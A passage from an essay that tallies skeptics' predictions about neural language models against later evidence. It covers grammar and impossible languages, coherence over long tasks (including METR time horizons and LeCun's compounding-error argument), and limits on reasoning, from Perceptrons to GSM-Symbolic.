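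Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg ran this test in 2016 on a recurrent network, a type that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained one version to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It made errors less than 1 percent of the time overall, but more often when nearby words suggested the wrong answer. A version trained only to predict text made many more errors of that kind. They concluded that predicting text was not enough for networks to learn such dependencies, and that networks would need more direct training on them. This is the most explicit claim in the record about a limit on learning grammar, and it came from people who were building networks. It lasted about two years, until Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained a recurrent network on text prediction alone in 2018 and found that it handled agreement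 reliably, even in grammatical but meaningless sentences modelled on Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

Later tests mostly use minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. The tester does not ask the model for an opinion but adds up the log-probabilities that it gives to the successive tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on:

log *P*(sentence) = log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) + …

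The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total. SyntaxGym, a public collection of 39 such test suites with about 4,000 sentences, covers agreement, questions and relative clauses, among other things. When Piantadosi wrote, a variant of GPT-2 had the best score on it, nearly 90 percent.

These models were trained on far more words than any child hears. Researchers set up a contest called BabyLM to test what networks can learn from less. One of its tests was BLiMP, a large collection of English sentence pairs in which the network has to pick the right sentence. According to Chesi, the winning system was right on about 85 percent of pairs after training on 100 million tokens, and about 80 percent after training on 10 million. Children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, so 10 million is roughly one to three years of listening. But the network went through those 10 million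 tokens 4,000 times, for a total of 40 billion.

The same system scored only 0.47 on a test of whether networks generalise by sentence structure or by surface features. Chesi takes results like this to show that the strong version of the argument still stands. But the strong version is about what no amount of data could teach, and this network had seen very little data, so its low score seems relevant only to the weak version. Chesi's follow-up article, *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025), is more persuasive on how averages can mislead. A system can score 50 percent by guessing, or by getting 90 percent on half of the constructions and 10 percent on the rest. The second pattern would mean that it had learned consistent rules, but that half of them were the opposite of the correct ones.

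Language models still make some grammatical errors, and *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) traces several of those on BLiMP to the frequency of adjacent word pairs. For example, models have trouble with agreement across a relative clause, where the adjacent word pairs are more common in the ungrammatical sentence. Linzen and colleagues described the same weakness ten years earlier.

Other researchers ask models what sentences mean. Katzir (2023) found that some versions of GPT struggled to work out who was chasing whom. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported in 2024 that models understood simple English statements less well than people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) describes a retest in which people had limited opportunity to reread. They got 73 percent right, against 76 percent for the model Falcon and 81 percent for GPT-4. A model from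 OpenAI's newer o1 series made no mistakes. The earlier gap therefore came at least partly from how the researchers had tested people.

The most negative recent report is *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, by Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025). The team, which included Gary Marcus, found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. This is useful evidence about one small model from early 2025, but the title makes a much broader claim. Failing to answer questions about grammar is also weak evidence that a model lacks grammar. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that models trained only to predict text seem unable to say explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, although their probabilities reflect the difference. Young children can't make such explicit judgements either,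 even though they speak well.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT appeared, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) gave "John is too stubborn to talk to" as a sentence that such programs might misinterpret. The sentence leaves out who would do the talking and whom they would talk to. English speakers take the talker to be anyone and the listener to be John, so they understand that there is no point in talking to John. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", which adds only one word, John is the talker.

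The essay explains how a learner of surface patterns could go wrong. Cutting "John ate an apple" to "John ate" leaves a sentence that means John ate something or other. If "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" worked the same way, cutting "Bill" would leave a sentence that means John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other. The three wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict, incorrectly" that the shortened sentence means this.

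On the day of publication, a commenter called justkevin tried the sentence on ChatGPT and posted the answer in a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), 37 minutes after the thread opened. The answer was that John is unwilling to listen to others and that communicating with him is difficult or impossible, which is the right reading. Piantadosi also reports that current models get the sentence right.

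A single answer from ChatGPT is weak evidence, because its answers vary. Chomsky had also been using the sentence in print since the 1980s, so ChatGPT's training data very probably included linguists' explanations of it. Results on related sentences are more mixed. In "Mary told John to leave", John is the one who should leave, but in "Mary promised John to leave", it is Mary. Carol Chomsky found in 1969 that children between five and ten often treat "promised" like "told". *The Curious Case of Control* (2022) predicted that language models would make the same mistake, since the "told" pattern is far more common. Most of the models tested did the opposite and treated "told" like "promised". So a year before the essay, models did have trouble with understood subjects, but they did not make the error that the frequency of the "told" pattern would suggest.

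The 2026 error analysis fits the essay's diagnosis better. English allows "John is fun to talk to" but not "John is likely to talk to" with no name after the final "to". *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* lists this contrast among the persistent errors and suggests that they occur because words like "likely" are much more frequent than words like "fun". Chomsky and colleagues were wrong about their own example but had a point about what can mislead a statistical learner.

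The construction is hard for children too. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) recounts Carol Chomsky's finding that children up to the age of ten may take "Donald is hard to see" to mean that Donald is doing the seeing. So even if ChatGPT had failed, that would not have shown that it lacked something every child has.

### Producing grammar and explaining it

Networks trained on text can produce grammatical language, so the limit claim that they cannot is false. No level of performance would contradict the separate claim that such networks do not explain *human* grammar. Chomsky already held a version of this second claim in 1968, which is relevant to whether the appeal to explanation is an ad hoc change.

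Piantadosi rejects both claims. Generative linguists have proposed many innate principles, such as limits on where a question word can come from in a sentence. Engineers built none of these into language models, and the models learned to handle most of the relevant sentences anyway. Piantadosi also argues that a trained network *is* a theory of language. Suppose that a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with its square, and writes down an equation that covers both:

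*F* = *α* · (1/*r*) + (1 − *α*) · (1/*r*²)

If the data fit best when *α* is close to 0, the physicist has chosen the second law. Fitting a parameter is therefore a way to compare theories, and in Piantadosi's view training does the same with billions of parameters.

Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, replies that the physicist started with two hypotheses and can tell from *α* which one the data support. A neural network can approximate practically any function, and nobody can recover the law from its parameters afterwards. Piantadosi concedes that researchers do not yet understand how the models work, but denies that a theory has to be simple enough for people to understand. Evidence about language models probably can't settle this, because the two disagree about what a theory is for.

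The argument about children is more tractable. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that children learn from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do. Piantadosi accepts a factor of at least a few thousand but thinks that most of the extra text teaches models about the world. He cites a finding that 10 to 100 million words are enough for most features of syntax, and predicted that networks will learn language from a human-sized amount of data after "small architectural tweaks". The BabyLM scores are encouraging for his prediction, though repeating the training text so much is not much like how children learn. Ramchand adds that children are trying to understand people, not to guess the next word, and concludes that the models' behaviour does not advance the question either way.

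Generative linguists differ about how much to concede. Chesi calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but deserved, and wants generative linguists to state their theories precisely and test them on a shared set of sentences. Yet Chesi writes in the follow-up that the models' success "strongly supports several key intuitions" of the generative tradition. Ramchand similarly argues that networks had to infer hidden sentence structure to predict text well, and that Chomsky was therefore right that statistical relationships between words are not enough. These claims would be more impressive if generative linguists had predicted the models' success, but the strong poverty-of-the-stimulus argument suggested that the models would fail.

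### Impossible languages

The 2023 essay objects that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. This is a much better prediction than the one about John. In an email that Marcus quotes in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky added that any improvement on human language would only make the flaw clearer, since the models would improve on impossible languages too. The prediction follows from Chomsky's core, and people who think that networks learn language in a roughly human way would not expect it.

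In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. They created artificial languages by altering English text, in some cases by random shuffling and in others by adding rules that depend on counting, such as placing a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. Linguists generally believe that no human language has such counting rules. The researchers then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language and compared their progress. The models had more difficulty with the impossible languages than with English. The counting rules provide stronger evidence than the random shuffles, which destroy information that any learner would need.

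*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports the opposing result. Probability is an awkward measure here, since a sentence can be improbable because it breaks a rule or merely because it is rare or silly. Piantadosi objects to the whole idea, arguing that nobody has established which languages are impossible and that many supposed universals of language have exceptions. If Kallini and colleagues are right, though, their result gives both sides some support. It suggests that these networks come with a bias toward human-like languages, and generative linguists have always said that a language learner needs a suitable bias.

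### Entries for the register

The record contains few skeptical claims about grammar, and none is plainly a revision of an earlier claim that failed. The closest to a retreat is a switch that Piantadosi complains about, from claiming that grammar cannot be learned from data to claiming that networks learn too much. That switch did at least yield a testable prediction.

| Claim | What would refute it | Outcome by December 2026 |
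|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, 1957: any statistical model treats "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal as equally remote from English | A statistical model that gives the first a higher probability | Refuted, though not by the kind of model Chomsky described |
| Strong poverty of the stimulus: no amount of data teaches grammar without innate help | Reliable grammar in a network with no built-in grammar | Refuted for ordinary sentences; Chesi disputes it for subtle ones |
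| Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016: text prediction is too weak a signal for learning agreement | Reliable agreement after text prediction alone | Refuted in 2018 |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: programs like ChatGPT "may well" misread the sentence about John | The correct reading | Failed the same day, in an informal test of a hedged claim |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: such programs learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Consistently easier learning of possible languages | Contested, with direct evidence against it since 2024 |
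| Piantadosi, for the other side: networks will learn language from human-sized data after small changes | Continued failure despite serious attempts | Open; about 80 percent on BLiMP from 10 million tokens, with heavy repetition |

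## The record on coherence over long texts and tasks

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), an essay for The Gradient, Gary Marcus granted that GPT-2 wrote fluently, usually stayed on topic and kept the same characters through a story. But he argued that it didn't understand the situations it described and couldn't follow even a simple sequence of events. Yann LeCun later argued more generally that models were likely to have trouble with long outputs because small errors add up. Researchers have tested both claims fairly directly.

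### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

Marcus gave GPT-2 the start of a passage and let it continue. Later in 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same with its successor in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, and found its grasp of the world "often seriously off". In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried many of the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

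| Start of the passage, shortened | Continuation in the original test | Continuation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more; the total is | GPT-2: five | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each; the total is | GPT-2: "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | 4 |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent | GPT-2: Creole | Greek |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now | GPT-2: "on that old genie in a little tower in England" | "in my purse" |
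| You pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice by mistake. You are very thirsty. So | GPT-3: you drink it and "You are now dead" | You take a sip to see if it spoils the taste |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway, so you have to | GPT-3: saw the door in half and remove the top half | Remove the table's legs |

Alexander credited the newer model with five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts he retried and four and a half of six GPT-3 prompts. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers, where the lawyer still wore a bathing suit to court but now had an excuse. These scores are rough because Alexander marked the answers himself, and Marcus had already noted that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. Alexander also reworded some prompts that the model had failed. When it continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish",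 he pointed out that Americans don't tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English. He was changing an assumption behind the test after a failure, but he did run a new test, asking for the likeliest first language of someone from Trenton, and the model answered English.

The prompts themselves show only flaws in two particular models, but Marcus drew a conclusion from them about the limits of the approach. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus thought this had given learning from data "every advantage in the world", and he took its failure as a sign to invest in other approaches. If he was right, a bigger model of the same kind should have kept miscounting trophies. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters, and people who retried the GPT-2 prompts on the original GPT-3 found that it handled them well.

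Those two models differed mainly in size. By 2022 size was no longer the main difference, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions. The last column of the table is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of size than Alexander's full title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, suggests.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker considered whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. He answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. His prediction was hedged but clear, and it soon proved wrong.

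The wager was with a reader called Vitor, who had argued that image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E confused the elements of a scene because they had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving this was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general AI. He and Alexander agreed on five scenes, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could get three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. He declared victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed his scoring, and won in 2025 with an OpenAI model that drew all five correctly. He had predicted that the model would be much bigger "but otherwise basically no different". OpenAI had also changed the design, so the result does not show that size was the reason for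 the improvement.

Skeptics can reply that published prompts, along with discussions of the right answers, may enter the training data of the next model. Testers can check this by writing fresh prompts with the same structure but different contents, such as one in which someone takes one of three saucepans from a sink. If a model gets 95 of 100 published prompts right but only 60 of 100 fresh ones, memory probably explains much of its score, but if it gets 93 fresh ones right, memory explains very little. The fresh prompts must be equally hard, which testers can confirm with an older model whose training ended before anyone published the first set, since it should do about equally well on both. Alexander informally tested for memorization by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, and concluded that OpenAI had not added the answers by hand.

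Marcus accepted in 2022 that a correct answer on any given example had become more likely. But Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes him as seeing "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem, the lack of models of the world, had gone away. Prompts of a few sentences can't settle whether it has, because they contain so little to keep track of. A task with hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones, is a much harder test.

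### LeCun's argument that errors compound

In talks from 2023 onward, LeCun argued that a system that writes one token after another is bound to go astray in long answers. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing afterwards can bring it back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

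The same formula applies to the steps of a task. With a 1 percent error rate per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 23,000. The chance drops to about one half after 69 steps. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

Now suppose the system can correct itself and repairs 99 of every 100 errors. Only the unrepaired errors count, so *e* falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 0.90, and the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half increases from 69 to about 6,900. The repairs take extra steps, but a hundred more would lower the 0.90 only slightly.

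The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its premises: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery.

The premise that a model cannot recover from its errors is the least plausible. A model can write that its last line was wrong and then redo it. An agent that writes software can run the program, read the error message and fix the fault. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measurements discussed below, attributes the growth in what models can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The network in an agent with tools still writes one token after another, and the tools only run what it has written, so although LeCun could call such an agent a redesign, the argument would be weak. He would have a stronger case in asking how often a model notices its errors when it has nothing to check them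 against, as when it chooses a bad research question and gets no error message.

At an error rate of 1 percent per step, a run of 1,000 steps contains ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, almost every run contains at least one. But if a single misunderstanding typically causes a hundred wrong steps in a row, the same average means about one misunderstanding in every ten runs, and roughly 90 percent of runs contain no errors. After a first mistake, though, dependence makes further errors more likely, because the model reads its own error as part of the context.

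A varying error rate has a similar effect. Suppose *e* is 0.0001 for half the tasks and 0.0199 for the other half. The average is still 0.01, yet the model completes about 45 percent of its 1,000-step tasks, because it succeeds on about 90 percent of the easy half. There are now data on whether real failures look like this.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It gives them generally the same instructions as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that successes in two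 hours and eight hours make a four-hour task. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

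METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, puts the time horizon of the 2023 versions of GPT-4 at about four minutes, that of OpenAI's o3 at two hours, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at over five hours. The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Citing that update, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives a doubling time of three to four months since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

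The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, mentions agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but a compiler is a hard test of coherence over a long text, because a name defined in one file has to mean the same thing in every other file that uses it. Cotra also suggests that many huge projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents can check each piece before starting the next, and errors compound less.

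### Testing the constant error rate

A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, the chance of success would halve each time a task grew by that length, and the model's 80 percent horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which would put its 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

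GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones than a constant error rate implies. For an eight-hour task, the constant rate gives a 9 percent chance of success, while a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two figures, gives about 26 percent.

METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts for about a third of the tasks and failed on all six for another third. If it had an even chance on every task near its horizon, all six attempts would have the same result for only about one task in 32. Most of the failures, then, came from particular tasks that GPT-5 could not do, and bad luck over many steps played a smaller part.

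This is evidence against LeCun's formula, but it is compatible with Marcus's view that models lack something specific. For it to support his view, Marcus would have to say in advance which tasks larger models will keep failing. Length alone is not a good guide to which tasks those will be. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

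### What the time horizon leaves out

The longest time horizons are the least certain. When METR revised its task suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and their doubling time to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

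Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the horizon's early growth thus required little improvement in AI capability.

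A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many purposes. A company would not let an agent issue refunds if half of them were wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve through GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent horizons gives a rough estimate of half a minute at 99 percent, which would mean that a model with a 50 percent horizon of over two hours can still be unreliable on small jobs. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, since the 50 and 80 percent trends have been very similar.

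METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and mostly involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and reports similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

Models do much worse on some real work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published data on its own staff's use of agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 80 percent success are 33 times what OpenAI finds internally for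 the same models, and 41 times what Google finds. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the extrapolation relies on a general index of AI capability, and some of the tasks that staff give agents may be impossible. But the gap is too large to blame entirely on the method. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

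METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, though the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. The claim that models' coherence is limited has the best chance of surviving on long, open-ended work. LeCun's formula doesn't distinguish such work from other tasks, because it has no term for whether anyone can check the result.

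### Entries for the register

| Claim | What would refute it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020: a network that learns only from text, however large, will not reliably keep track of simple situations | Reliable answers to fresh prompts of the same kind from a larger network | Refuted for short everyday situations, partly by size and partly by further training |
| Pinker, 2022: larger GPTs will probably repeat the blunders of earlier ones | Larger models that avoid them | Failed; a hedged claim |
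| LeCun, 2023: errors compound, so systems that write token by token cannot stay correct over long outputs without a major redesign | Frequent success on tasks with thousands of dependent steps | Refuted for long tasks with checkable results; open for work that is hard to check |
| Alexander, 2022, for the other side: by June 2025 an image model will draw at least three of five complex scenes correctly | Failure on three or more scenes | Came true, though the winning model was not simply a larger one |

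## The record on reasoning, from proved limits to solved problems

Critics have better grounds for claiming that neural networks have limits in reasoning than in grammar or coherence, because mathematicians have proved that some networks cannot perform certain computations. But each proof covers a specific kind of network under specific conditions, so anyone who uses one to forecast what neural networks will never do has to assume that engineers will stay within those conditions.

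### Exclusive-or and the single layer

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A single-layer perceptron, about the simplest neural network that can learn, multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold *θ*. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
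- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

The two middle conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*, which contradicts the last condition. No training procedure can solve the problem with this network, because the required weights don't exist. Adding a layer solves it. One unit detects whether either input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's.

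In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved limits for a much stronger machine. Its first stage can have any number of units, and each can compute any function of the part of the image it receives. The second stage takes a weighted vote and compares it with a threshold. If each unit receives only a small region, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece. The proof uses a long figure whose two ends can each take two forms. The figure starts in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Since no unit receives both ends, the effects of the two changes on the vote add up. For the machine to classify the joined figures correctly, each change alone must push the vote over the threshold. Both together then push it further over, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. This is the exclusive-or problem again,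 with the two ends as the inputs.

They proved something similar about parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd. For two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, explains why at least one unit has to take input from every point. The last point could make the total odd or even, so the parity can't be determined from the others alone.

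These theorems don't cover networks with several layers of trainable units, which nobody in 1969 knew how to train well. Minsky and Papert still expected little from such networks. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, quotes their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and considers it the worst misjudgment in modern technology. That seems harsh, since they labelled it an intuition and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, recounts that researchers had more powerful learning rules by the early 1980s, and that the networks they trained with them showed the judgment was too hasty.

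*Perceptrons* also contains an early claim about scaling. Its introduction says that the machines of the time worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that this "isn't usually improved much by increasing the size and running time". This was probably an accurate report of the experiments of the 1960s. Minsky and Papert added that learning much at a reasonable speed requires a good deal of initial structure, which is close to what Gary Marcus tells engineers today. In the 1988 edition they went further and wrongly predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, the method of repeated small steps that developers now use for every large language model, would fail to scale up. They expected such networks to get stuck at settings that no small step could improve, to need enormous weights, and to learn too slowly.

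Many people took the theorems to prove the conjecture. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* contrasts the theorem that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or with the popular belief that neural networks in general cannot compute it. Funding and interest fell for more than a decade, though the book was not the only cause. Berkeley points out that symbolic programs such as STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in simple English, looked more impressive at the time.

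### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer with 100 layers processes its input in 100 successive stages, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. It can do a lot in parallel at each stage, but it can't add stages for a longer question. This matters when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list shows which two cups a magician swaps at each move. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps one at a time, but a long list has more swaps than the network has layers.

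The cup problem probably has no clever parallel solution, though some problems that look sequential do. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, even if the circuits get wider as the input gets longer. The cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, which is the standard conjecture, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

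Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how writing intermediate steps before answering changes what a transformer can compute.

| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which leaves out the cup problem |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more; still not whether a route exists between two points in a city of one-way streets |
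| About *n* | The cup problem, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input |
| About *n*² | Whether the route exists |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

The cup problem shows why this works. If the network writes down the ball's position after each swap, each new token depends only on the previous position and the next swap, so the network can compute it in one pass. In the general proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records a symbol and the direction in which the machine moves. To read the tape, the network adds up all the past moves to get the machine's current position, then looks back for the last token that recorded a symbol there.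 Imitating *t* steps therefore takes *t* tokens.

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens), a small change to the usual design, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, which training might not find. The limits on transformers that answer at once don't depend on the design changes and have held up. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still put such transformers inside TC⁰, while transformers that can write without limit can imitate any Turing machine.

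This theory made some good predictions. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on the kinds of problems that the theorems single out, and others in which GPT-4 did worse as problems required more sequential steps. The theory also explains why models do better when they write out their reasoning. But to forecast that transformers will never reason through many steps, one must also assume that they will answer immediately, and developers soon trained them to write thousands of tokens first. The theorems also don't rule out success on lists of any particular length, since a deeper network can follow more swaps in a single pass.

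### "Three plus five equals"

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed that no model trained only to predict text could complete "Three plus five equals". As evidence, they presented five attempts by GPT-2, which answered seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a conversation without giving a number.

They ran GPT-2 in December 2019, and their paper appeared in July 2020. By then OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, another model trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 percent of three-digit ones.

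A model could have memorised that three plus five is eight, so it is puzzling that Bender and Koller chose a sum that must appear all over the web. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for three-digit sums, because there are about a million of them and OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 test sums it searched for in the training text. Still, GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and its accuracy would not have fallen so fast if it had fully learned the rule for carrying digits. The claim that no pure language model could do Bender and Koller's sum was therefore proved wrong almost at once, but the same results gave some support to Marcus's narrower worry about rules that hold for every number.

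Their octopus thought experiment is harder to refute. A chatbot that gives sensible advice about bears was trained on a lot of text about them, so its success is weak evidence of what a learner that has never encountered bears could do.

### New numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular collection of primary-school arithmetic problems. Models had improved greatly on it by 2024, but the questions were public, so the models might have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They gave these versions to 25 models, along with eight worked examples.

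Scores varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, by over 12 percentage points for one small Google model and about 15 for one from Microsoft. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Accuracy also fell as the team added clauses to the questions. One problem asks for the price of a phone call charged at one rate for the first ten minutes and a lower rate afterwards. Harder versions add a third rate and then a discount on large bills.

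In another experiment, they added details to math problems that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered one model's accuracy by over 65 percent, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, became significantly less accurate. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting detail generally didn't restore the lost accuracy.

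Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The variation between sets is poor evidence for this. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically differ by about four and a half standard deviations, or 18 points. Even if the model is certain to get half of the questions right and has a 60 percent chance on the rest, the expected gap is still nearly 16 points. The gaps of 12 and 15 points are therefore about what chance would produce. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in 2025.

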